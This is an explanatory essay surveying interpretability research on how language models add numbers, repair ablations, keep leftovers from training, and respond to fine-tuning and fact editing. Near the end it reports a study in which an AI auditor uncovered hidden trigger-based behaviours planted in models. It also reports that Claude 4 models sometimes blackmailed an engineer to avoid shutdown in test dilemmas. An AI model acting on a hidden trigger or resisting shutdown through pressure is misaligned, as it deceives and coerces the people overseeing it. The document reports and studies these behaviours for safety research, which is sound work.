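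Sharing one adder across tasks is the opposite of fracture, in which each task would have its own. It looks roundabout, because the model already stores the months on their own circle and could in principle rotate around that. But it isn't clearly needless, because separate adders for 7 weekdays, 12 months and 24 hours would take more machinery.

The detour does lead to errors. The model answers 82% of month questions correctly when it has to add at most 12 months, and most of its mistakes involve going past December. The addition itself is often correct. When Feucht and colleagues transplanted sums from month questions that the model had got wrong, 63% of the transplants revealed the correct sum. For "twenty months after October", for instance, the model could reach 30 and then fail to turn it into June.

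Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, trained a small set of extra weights to bring the model's representations of the starting month and the number of months to add closer to perfect circles, without training on the answers. Accuracy on a wider range of month questions rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, about as much as with ordinary training on the answers. But transplanting just the improved circles into the original model raised its accuracy only to 37.3%. Most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere in the model's activity, so the circles can't be the whole mechanism.

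Circles alone are also weak evidence of an algorithm. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every trained model they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number appears in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger ten-number pattern than a transformer trained on the same data, but a simple readout of the LSTM couldn't identify a number's last digit better than chance. The transplants are therefore much better evidence than the circles.

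### Adding 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They replaced the model's neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, then followed how those features influence one another. They found two parallel paths.

| Stage | Rough path | Exact path |
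|---|---|---|
| Read a number | It is near 57 | It ends in 9 |
| Combine the two | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | It is near 92 | It ends in 5 |

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the right answer. This works as long as the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. If the estimate had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85. A model that adds this way should therefore sometimes be off by exactly ten.

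Children add with a single method that goes column by column, so they can't finish the tens until they have carried the 1. The model's two paths work on the sum's size and its last digit at the same time. This saves steps, which matters because a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to produce its next token. Each path supplies information that the other lacks, and neither exists to correct the other, as a patch would.

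One experiment supports this reading. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active when the model completes a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number plus 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model wrote 1998 instead. The last digit changed correctly and the decade stayed the same, so the two paths look more like a sensible division of labour than a kludge.

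Similarly, the helix's circles with shorter periods determine the last digit, while the circle with the longest period and the line give the size. The trace and the helix could describe the same method, although they come from different models.

When asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The trace showed nothing like that method.

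Lindsey and colleagues say that their traces gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples therefore probably favour mechanisms that are easy to follow, and even some of those are less tidy than the addition example. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but it also uses a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

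Another trace contains a possible kludge. The model seems to recognise English quotation marks and then suppress features that make the English word "large" less likely. Promoting "large" directly would be simpler. But the suppressed features also promote the word's equivalents in other languages, so suppressing them may still be useful.

None of these studies traced addition in a model released in 2026. Fu and colleagues found that a simple readout can identify last digits almost perfectly in models with up to 671 billion weights. This result suggests that larger models also organise numbers well, but not that they add them in the same way.

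### A board game and a line of text

Researchers have had a similar disagreement about OthelloGPT, a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It learned to predict legal moves without being shown a board. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that its internal activity nevertheless represents the positions of the pieces, and many people took this as evidence that language models can build a model of the world. According to Nikankin and colleagues, a 2024 analysis then showed that the network uses many heuristics to predict legal moves.

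Both can be true, because a network can use a pile of rules to work out the position on the board. The separate rules may also be necessary. In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own. A program can apply that one rule to each line of squares in turn, but a transformer can't loop back through its layers while predicting a move, so it may need separate neurons for different lines.

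Line-breaking is a clearer example of orderly structure outside arithmetic. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit, although it sees tokens rather than a page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model represents the number of characters so far on the line, from 1 to 150, as positions along a twisting curve in only about six dimensions.

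Certain attention heads rotate this curve so that the current count lines up with the line's width just before the end of the line. Several heads with different rotations can together distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, which one head can't do alone. Later layers represent the remaining space and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, which makes it easy to check whether the word fits. Ablating the directions that represent the count seriously worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

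A straight line would be simpler than a curve but would work less well. It would have to be very long to keep 150 positions distinguishable, and an attention head has no simple way to detect that two positions on it are close together. The counting also takes several heads, because each head in the first layer can only write along a nearly straight line and it takes a combination of them to make a curve.

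The mechanism also has by-products. Representing 150 positions in so few dimensions makes the representations of some widely separated counts slightly similar, which is a spandrel. Gurnee and colleagues also found character sequences that disrupt the attention heads and cause the model to get the length of a line wrong.

Their study shows that the choice of description can make a mechanism look messier than it is. They first saw the counter as a family of separate features, each active over its own range of counts, with many connections to other features. They call this fragmentation a "complexity tax". The same counter is much simpler when described as one curve and a few rotations. A long list of rules, such as the one for arithmetic, could likewise come partly from studying neurons one at a time.

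### What mistakes can't reveal

If a network had several disconnected versions of one concept, a small change in wording might switch it from a good version to a bad one, so inconsistent answers could be evidence of fracture. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a minimum number of words, and wrote nine variations of each. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it followed all ten versions in only 78.4% of cases, a relative drop of 18.3%.

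Rewording explains only part of that drop. Three of the nine variations rephrase the original, three add another instruction, and three change the requirement or the task. The scoring also contributes, because a model that fails any of the ten versions fails the whole set. The last column below shows the scores GPT-5 would get if it failed each version independently, at the same rate as it fails the originals.

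| Versions that all have to succeed | GPT-5's score | Score with independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Original and three rewordings | 90.4% | 84.6% |
| Original and three with an added instruction | 86.5% | 84.6% |
| Original and three with a changed requirement or task | 88.7% | 84.6% |
| All ten | 78.4% | 65.8% |

GPT-5 was more consistent than that in every row. Its failures cluster on particular prompts, as they would if some instructions were harder than others. Chance also plays a part. When Dong and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-4B three attempts at each version and counted the best one, it overtook Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest open model on a single attempt. A model that succeeds on a second or third try has a mechanism that can follow the instruction, even if that mechanism doesn't always work.

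Fracture is a claim about what happens inside a network, so researchers have to test it there, because behaviour can mislead them. Llama-3.1-8B uses the same adder for months as for plain numbers, and often the sum is right even when the answer is wrong. Someone who saw it add 20 and 10 correctly but fail on "twenty months after October" might wrongly conclude that it had a separate, worse adder for months. Good behaviour can mislead too, as the matching pictures from the two skull networks showed.

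### Does more data unify a concept?

Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to be more common where training examples are sparse, which would make models perform worst at the edges of human knowledge. On this view, a model might have one good version of a concept for familiar topics and several partial versions for unfamiliar ones. One of their examples is a network that learns arithmetic separately for calculus and for physics, so improving one wouldn't improve the other.

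The evidence on arithmetic fits the first half of this proposal. Numbers, months and hours are common in text, and Llama-3.1-8B has one adder for all of them. Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that the line-breaking mechanism may be so crisp because the model does the task so well, and line-breaking is a natural task for a model trained on ordinary text.

The gradient-trained skull network was fractured even though its training data covered every pixel. That is a problem for the proposal if coverage means seeing every input. But the network only had to draw one skull, so the variety of situations that require a concept may matter more than the number of examples.

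Fu and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained transformers with 300 million weights on altered versions of the same text. When each passage contained at most two numbers, the models organised numbers much less clearly by their last digit. When the researchers replaced every number with a random one, keeping only the overall frequencies, that organisation disappeared. So the training text had to contain numbers in meaningful combinations with words and with each other. Architecture also mattered, since the LSTM failed on the unaltered text until the researchers added connections that carry information past its layers.

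These experiments measured how well a model organises numbers, but a model that organises them well could still have several separate adders. A more direct test would be to ablate the 28 shared neurons in Llama-3.1-8B while the model does sums in both common and rare settings, such as ordinary dates and dates in an obscure calendar. If the model uses separate, scattered mechanisms for rare settings, the ablation should do less damage there.

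## Do networks keep backup parts and leftovers from earlier training?

Ablation can make an important part of a language model look unimportant, because other parts often make up for the one that researchers switched off. Much of this compensation, called self-repair, has causes other than backup parts, although it looks like evidence that networks keep backups as organisms do.

### Mary, John and the backup heads

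The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others use this to steer attention away from that name. Three "name mover" heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The model scored the right name higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference across all of them was 3.56.

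Two more heads attend to "Mary" but lower its score. Wang and colleagues guess that these negative heads make the model's predictions less confident, which limits the loss when it is wrong.

The researchers then ablated all three name movers, replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about three unrelated names. The right name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the most influence and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of them had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favoured John.

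Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this takeover in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their sentences, ablating the name movers reduced the lead from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal output reduced the lead by another 0.57. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so the two groups pass the test for redundancy, at least on this task.

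### How large is the repair?

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-weight model completing facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. When they ablated one layer of attention heads, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late layers of neurons, which normally lower the most likely answer's score, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

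Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while the models processed ordinary text. They compared each head's direct contribution to the correct word's score with the drop in that score when the head was removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score drops by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. Several models showed some repair for many of their later-layer heads, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

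Part of this comes from layer normalisation, in which a transformer divides its running sum by the sum's overall size before turning it into scores. Suppose the sum has two numbers, 4 for the right answer and 3 for everything else. Its size is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the right answer gets 4/5, or 0.8. Now ablate a head that supplied 1 of the 4. If the model still divided by 5, the right answer would get 0.6. But the size has shrunk to about 4.24, so the right answer gets about 0.71. This undoes more than half of the drop, although no other part of the model has responded.

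Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution, a figure they describe as directional rather than precise. Rescaling matters less in other experiments. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling fixed, GPT-2's backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

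### Backups or brakes?

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 had backup parts because it was trained with dropout, which rewards a network for working with parts missing. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break parts, which would also make backups useful.

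Without some pressure of this kind, nothing in training rewards building a spare, because the loss never measures how the network would perform with a part missing. But even without a spare, removing a part can do less damage than expected if a later part was partly cancelling its effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's score, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3. This looks as if the neuron repaired 70% of the damage.

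GPT-2's negative heads work this way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) replaced the signal these heads receive from the name movers. The negative heads then attended about equally to both names, so they no longer singled out the correct name to suppress.

Ahmad and colleagues looked for brakes in four models judging whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the verdict. The researchers gradually weakened these neurons' signal and then reversed it. A spare should do nothing at first and then switch on, whereas a brake's opposition to the signal should shrink in proportion to it from the start. Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 responded reliably, 52 against the signal and 16 with it. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted those at two others with a typical error of 9% of each part's range.

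Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of opposition that existed before the ablation. The ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere, because they chose parts that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Their account also fits some of GPT-2's heads better than others. They found the same proportional response in seven of the ten heads they could test, but a head can respond this way without being a brake. The backup heads already promoted the right answer before the ablation and promoted it more afterwards.

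*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the two kinds of response. In one experiment, researchers removed the earlier heads' direct signal from the input of selected later heads and left the rest of the model unchanged. The brakes weakened, but the backup heads barely changed and responded only when the earlier heads were ablated completely. Language models therefore seem to have both brakes and backups, which respond through different routes.

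The heads' backup role may still be a spandrel. Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2's backup heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text even when nothing is ablated. Perhaps several heads can copy names, and the first to do so signals to the others that the job is done. Training would then have favoured the later heads for the sentences in which they do the copying, and their usefulness after an ablation would be a by-product. Rushing and Nanda call this speculative, and some basic kinds of head don't seem to have backups. A direct test would be to ablate the backups across a wide range of text, with the name movers intact, and see which predictions get worse.

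### Layers that undo each other's work

A brake could also be a patch, if it corrects an error that a simpler network wouldn't make. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a lot of braking in models with nothing ablated. The researchers compared what each layer adds to the running sum with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, the two pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. If both contributions are the same size, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

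In copies of OLMo 7B saved during training, there was no consistent opposition 5% of the way through, but it had appeared by 21%. It then grew stronger despite weight decay, which suggests either that no smooth path leads to a simpler solution or that the cancellation is useful.

Patrawala and colleagues think it is useful. They suggest that one layer produces several possible meanings for a token, and the next gathers more context and rules out the wrong ones. For the "202" in "1,808,202", the possible meanings might include hundreds, thousands and millions. Corrections are most common on numbers, dates and punctuation, which supports this idea because the meaning of those tokens depends heavily on the surrounding text. But the researchers didn't test the idea directly, and they leave open whether a better architecture could avoid the extra work. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show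 the pattern, so transformers can work without it, though perhaps not as well.

### Why training history matters

Leftovers are harder to identify than backups, because a finished network doesn't show what its parts used to do. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra argues that researchers who study only finished networks are likely to mistake a pleasing story for an explanation. She compares them to Europeans who used to believe that small birds felt honoured to raise a cuckoo's chick. The birds' behaviour made sense only when naturalists considered how the cuckoo's habits had evolved.

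Saphra warns against just-so stories, in which a researcher finds a tidy pattern in a network and assumes that the network uses it. The pattern could be a side effect of training, like the spandrels that Gould and Lewontin described, or it could have lost its use, like the human tailbone. Saphra considers such leftovers plausible because language models behave very differently early and late in training. She recommends repeating any analysis on several copies saved during training, but accepts that claims about causes also require experiments.

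Ablating parts of the finished network isn't enough either. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023), which Saphra co-wrote, describes how a leftover could look like a working part. Suppose an early structure is no longer useful, but a later part has learned to cancel its output. If researchers ablate only the early structure, the later part keeps subtracting an output that is no longer there. The network's output then gets worse, which makes the leftover look essential.

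### Did BERT need its grammar heads?

Chen and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. If the missing word is "nests", for example, one head may attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds". These heads appeared abruptly, about 20,000 to 30,000 steps into training, and the model got better at grammar soon afterwards.

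To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the loss to penalise attention between grammatically related words in some runs and reward it in others. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps. In the grammar test, a model chooses the acceptable sentence from a pair, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Attention between related words | Loss (lower is better) | Language-understanding tasks | Grammar test |
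|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Penalising the heads throughout training made the models worse at grammar, which is evidence that the heads aren't just a side effect. Yet those models kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over guessing, so they had learned much of their grammar in some other way. Rewarding the heads didn't help with grammar and made the model worse at everything else.

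A brief early penalty improved the model slightly, though the benefit faded with longer training. Models penalized for more than about 6,000 steps had begun to learn a competing strategy, and after long enough suppression the grammar heads never made their usual sudden appearance. Lifting the penalty while models were shifting to the competing strategy produced the worst models. What a network learns first can therefore keep it from reaching other solutions, much as the laryngeal nerve's early position in the embryo limits the route it can take later.

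These experiments show that the heads help a model learn grammar, but not that the finished model still uses them, because the penalty always started at the beginning of training. To test whether the heads later become leftovers, researchers could let them form and start penalising them only after the model has learned grammar, while training continues.

### An ability that appears and then fades

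Training sometimes removes a mechanism that developed earlier. In-context learning is the ability to use examples in a prompt without any change to the weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on an artificial task that could be solved either by using the examples in the prompt or by memorising the answers. The models first learned to use the examples, then gradually switched to memory, while the training loss kept falling.

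Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, worked out what happened inside a two-layer transformer. Each prompt showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then another example of one of them, which the network had to label. The researchers swapped the two labels to tell which strategy the network was using. Early in training, it gave the label shown beside the matching character. Later, it gave the label it had memorised for that character, but only if it could copy that label from the prompt.

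The second layer's heads do the copying in both strategies, and they hardly changed during the switch. The first layer's heads initially linked each label to the character before it, but later attended only to their own token. When the researchers put the finished second layer into earlier copies of the network, those copies behaved almost exactly as before. Freezing the first layer stopped the switch. Training had converted the first layer and reused the second, so little of the old mechanism was left over.

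The finished network may still be needlessly complicated. A network with one layer can learn the final strategy, but the two-layer network depends on both layers. Blocking the first layer's influence on what the second layer copies reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 59.3%, and guessing would give 50%. This dependence on both layers may simply result from how two-layer networks learn this task, rather than being left over from the abandoned strategy. When Singh and colleagues trained networks only on data that in-context learning couldn't solve, the second layer still passed through a stage in which it could have supported in-context learning.

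In-context learning persisted instead of fading when one of the characters in the prompt was exactly the same image as the one to be labelled. This was also true in a 12-layer model.

### Traces in larger models

Saved copies of larger models also show training replacing early structure. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared features in Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Detectors for particular tokens faded, while detectors for grammatical categories emerged and grew stronger. Traces of the faded features may remain, too weak for this method to find.

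Relearning can reveal traces of earlier training. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on one language and then switched them to another, like children adopted from abroad. When later retrained on the first language, these models had a head start over models without that history. The researchers also swapped layers between the two kinds of model to locate the advantage. Something from the first language had clearly survived, but the models may have been using it for the second language too, which would make it a reused part rather than a leftover.

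### How to prove that a part is a leftover

Showing that a part does nothing now and once did something is a good start, but the cases above suggest a stricter standard.

| Evidence | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Ablating the part in an earlier copy damages an ability the network had at the time | A part that never became useful |
| The same part can be followed from copy to copy into the finished network | A new part that happens to look like the old one |
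| Ablating it in the finished network, together with anything that cancels it, does no harm on a wide range of inputs | A part that still has a job, perhaps a rare one |
| Networks trained without the early need for it don't have it | A part that this kind of network would develop anyway |

None of these studies provides all four kinds of evidence. BERT's grammar heads were useful early on, but nobody has shown that they become idle later. The companion circles in Zhong and colleagues' modular-addition network have the opposite problem, since it is only a conjecture that they were useful earlier.

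The first kind of evidence can be especially hard to get from a language model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed several circuits through ten copies of OLMo-2-1B saved during training. For most of the main stage of training, the model did little better than guessing on three of the tasks, including addition, so ablation could not make it much worse. Removing a few random parts also lowered accuracy a lot, which makes it harder to tell what any one part contributes. Modular addition is a better place to start, because small networks learn it almost perfectly and researchers can easily save a copy every few steps.

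## What happens when a trained network is patched, edited or made to forget?

Developers keep changing networks after the main training is over. They fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples, and sometimes try to correct single facts or remove dangerous knowledge. Network development most resembles evolution at this stage, because each change starts from a system that already works.

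### A thin layer over old abilities

In small transformers, fine-tuning often leaves old abilities in place and adds a small mechanism on top of them. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) calls this addition a wrapper. The researchers used artificial tasks so that they would know what each network could do before fine-tuning. In the main experiment, a network learned to count how often a letter such as "a" appears in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count "b", and in some versions every fine-tuning string had exactly one more "b" than "a".

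The network could therefore get the right answer by counting the a's and adding 1. For a string with four a's, this gives 5, which is correct if the string has five b's but wrong if it has two. Networks took this shortcut when only one in a thousand of their earlier counting examples had involved counting b's. When three in ten had, the networks learned to count b's properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern.

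The networks that took the shortcut became bad at counting a's, but deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and made the new one worse. A simple readout of the networks' activity could also still recover the number of a's. These results were clearest when fine-tuning used a hundredth of the original learning rate. At a tenth, the readout became less accurate in the networks that had taken the shortcut, so fine-tuning with larger steps can change more of the original computation.

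A wrapped counter meets both conditions for a kludge. Counting the b's directly would be simpler, and the network counts a's instead because the machinery for counting a's was already there.

Jain and colleagues also trained language models on simple children's stories, then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. The most effective method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a comparison model that had never been trained on twists. When the researchers then trained both kinds of model to write twists, the fine-tuned ones reached 44–56% after 30 steps and the comparison model reached 31%. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories. The loss, which is better evidence, fell within 300 steps in the fine-tuned models to a level that no comparison model ever reached.

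Jain and colleagues consider recognising a twist necessary for modelling stories, so the part of the surviving machinery that recognises twists may still have been useful rather than a leftover.

### New behaviour from old neurons

Shone and Dunlap looked for the same kind of reuse in larger language models by comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining, the long first stage of training.

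They also tested whether this helps an auditor find out what a model has secretly learned. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work, gives the results. The auditor was an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, which examined 58 models with hidden behaviours three times with each set of tools.

| What the auditor could use | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
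| Outputs, and pushing the model further in the directions that fine-tuning had changed most | 61% |
| Both, and readings of individual neurons | 75% |

One model brought up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor identified it in all three attempts using the neuron readings.

The last 14 percentage points are indirect evidence of reuse, because the readings would be little help if fine-tuning had given the neurons new meanings. But the models were fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of extra weights and restricts how much the model can change. That restriction may itself favour reuse.

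### Does alignment training reach beyond its examples?

A thin wrapper might work only in situations like those in its training data. Alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, sometimes has this weakness. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model, Claude, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Seven months earlier, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) had reported that some of Anthropic's alignment training carries over to very different situations.

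Their experiments produced both outcomes. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of examples and measured how often it still took such actions, averaged over three tests.

| Fine-tuning examples | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
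| An AI in a similar dilemma avoids the harmful action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with responses that explain the AI's values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples resembled the tests least but worked best for the amount of data used. The model trained on them also did best on a broader check for misaligned behaviour. Answer quality mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act).

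Lindsey's remark is compatible with these results. The more obvious approach, training on the right action alone, barely helped even on dilemmas much like the training examples. The advice set came from a long series of trials.

Kutasov and colleagues' explanation for the original failures also makes safety training look like a wrapper. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, while the tests let the model use software tools. They think that where the training left gaps, the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, partly from science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

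These experiments measured behaviour, so they don't show how deep the changes went. A small change to widely shared machinery, such as whatever determines which character a model plays, could affect what the model does everywhere. The same fine-tuning can also affect models differently depending on their earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents about a different set of intended values, then gave both identical alignment fine-tuning. The two models ended up with different values.

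### Changing a single fact

Model editing aims for something narrower than fine-tuning, a change to one fact that leaves everything else alone. The best-known method is ROME, or Rank-One Model Editing, which Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It changes one table of weights in one layer. The table, W, turns the activity of the layer's neurons, k, into what the layer adds to the running sum, v:

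v = Wk

ROME treats this table as a memory, in which k is a key and v is the value stored under it. Suppose someone wants a model to place the Space Needle in Chicago instead of Seattle. The edit then takes four steps, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) sets out for another type of network:

1. Choose a layer. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which scrambles the subject's name and then restores the activity of different parts to see which bring back the right answer. It pointed to neurons in the middle layers.
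2. Run the model on "Space Needle" and record the neurons' activity at the last token of the name. This is the key, k*.
3. Use gradient descent to find a value, v*, that would make the model answer "Chicago" if the layer produced it at that point. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) adds that ROME also uses sample inputs whose outputs should stay the same.
4. Add a table of changes, Δ, to the weights so that the key now produces the new value.

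A table that does this is

Δ = (v* − Wk*)uᵀ / (uᵀk*)

where u is a list of numbers that determines which keys the edit responds to. The change is "rank-one" because every row of Δ is a multiple of the same list. For the Space Needle's key, the layer's output changes by exactly v* − Wk*. For any other key k, it changes by a fraction of that amount, uᵀk/uᵀk*.

A layer with two neurons is enough to show the difficulty. The table gives that fraction for three keys and two choices of u.

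| Subject and key | With u = (2, 1) | With u = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (2, 1) | 100% | 100% |
| Another landmark (1, 2) | 80% | 0% |
| A film (1, −2) | 0% | 133% |

Either choice moves the Space Needle but disturbs one of the other subjects, and with two neurons no choice can leave both unchanged. Real layers have thousands of neurons, which gives much more room to avoid such disturbance. ROME picks u using statistics about the keys that occur in ordinary text. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites a later method, AlphaEdit, which restricts the change to directions that don't affect the knowledge to be preserved. This works as long as such directions remain.

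A rank-one edit also leaves a trace in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this trace to identify which layer was edited, and uses the edited weights to identify what kind of fact was changed.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the place where a model seems to store a fact doesn't predict where editing works best. ROME had seemed to confirm that causal tracing finds where facts are stored, because editing there worked, and Hase and colleagues point out that many researchers had used edits to check their claims about location. But a successful edit at one place doesn't show that the place is necessary or best, or that editing works better where the evidence for storage is stronger. Some researchers now skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, applies ROME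 to moral judgements at the editing software's default layer.

The running sum explains why an edit can work outside the layers where a fact is mainly stored. A layer that contributes little to "Seattle" can still add enough in favour of "Chicago" to change the answer. ROME's update overwrites what one layer produces for the Space Needle, but the other layers can still support "Seattle", in which case the edit is closer to a patch than to a replacement.

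Removing a fact takes many more changes. Shone and Dunlap tried to remove 18 facts, and according to 凤凰网, 15 of them required changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. Self-repair may account for some of those changes. When the researchers disabled the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American author, instead of Gabriel García Márquez. The remaining clues evidently still pointed to the right region and profession.

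### Implied facts and repeated edits

If the Space Needle moved to Chicago, it would also be in Illinois and in a different time zone. Cohen and colleagues (2023) call these consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They tested prominent editing methods and found that these often failed to update the implied facts consistently. Their test covers only a small fraction of the possible consequences and leaves out those that take more than two steps of reasoning.

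Meng and colleagues write that a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. This separate storage looks like fracture. An edited model also tends to invent plausible but false details to go with its new fact.

The small disturbances also add up over repeated edits. If keys pointed in random directions in a layer with d neurons, and u were the same as k*, each edit would typically disturb another fact by 1/√d of the edit's size. Random disturbances partly cancel, so after n edits the total would be about √(n/d) of the size of one edit. In a layer with 6,400 neurons, this is about 1% after one edit, 10% after 64, and 100% after 6,400. Real keys are more alike than random ones, so the damage should come sooner, though a better choice of u should delay it.

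Edits conflict sooner when several are about the same subject. ROME takes the key from the subject's name, so the Space Needle's city and its height have nearly the same key but need different values. *Revisiting Ripple Effects* cites a method designed for these conflicts, as well as research showing that editing can harm a model's general abilities.

ROME was designed to edit only one fact at a time, as a tool for studying how models store knowledge. GRACE handles long series of edits by storing corrections in a separate lookup table and leaving the original weights unchanged. This avoids accumulated damage to the weights, but the old errors remain in them while the list of exceptions grows, so a model maintained this way for years would be a deliberate kludge.

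### Removing a bad habit

A habit that affects many answers may be easier to edit than a fact. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that MIT researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly edit a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra inspected the weights, ran tests and changed about 0.016% of the model's weights, without using gradient descent to choose the changes.

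| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, a competition mathematics test | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, a test of school mathematics | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| Following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that ran into the length limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

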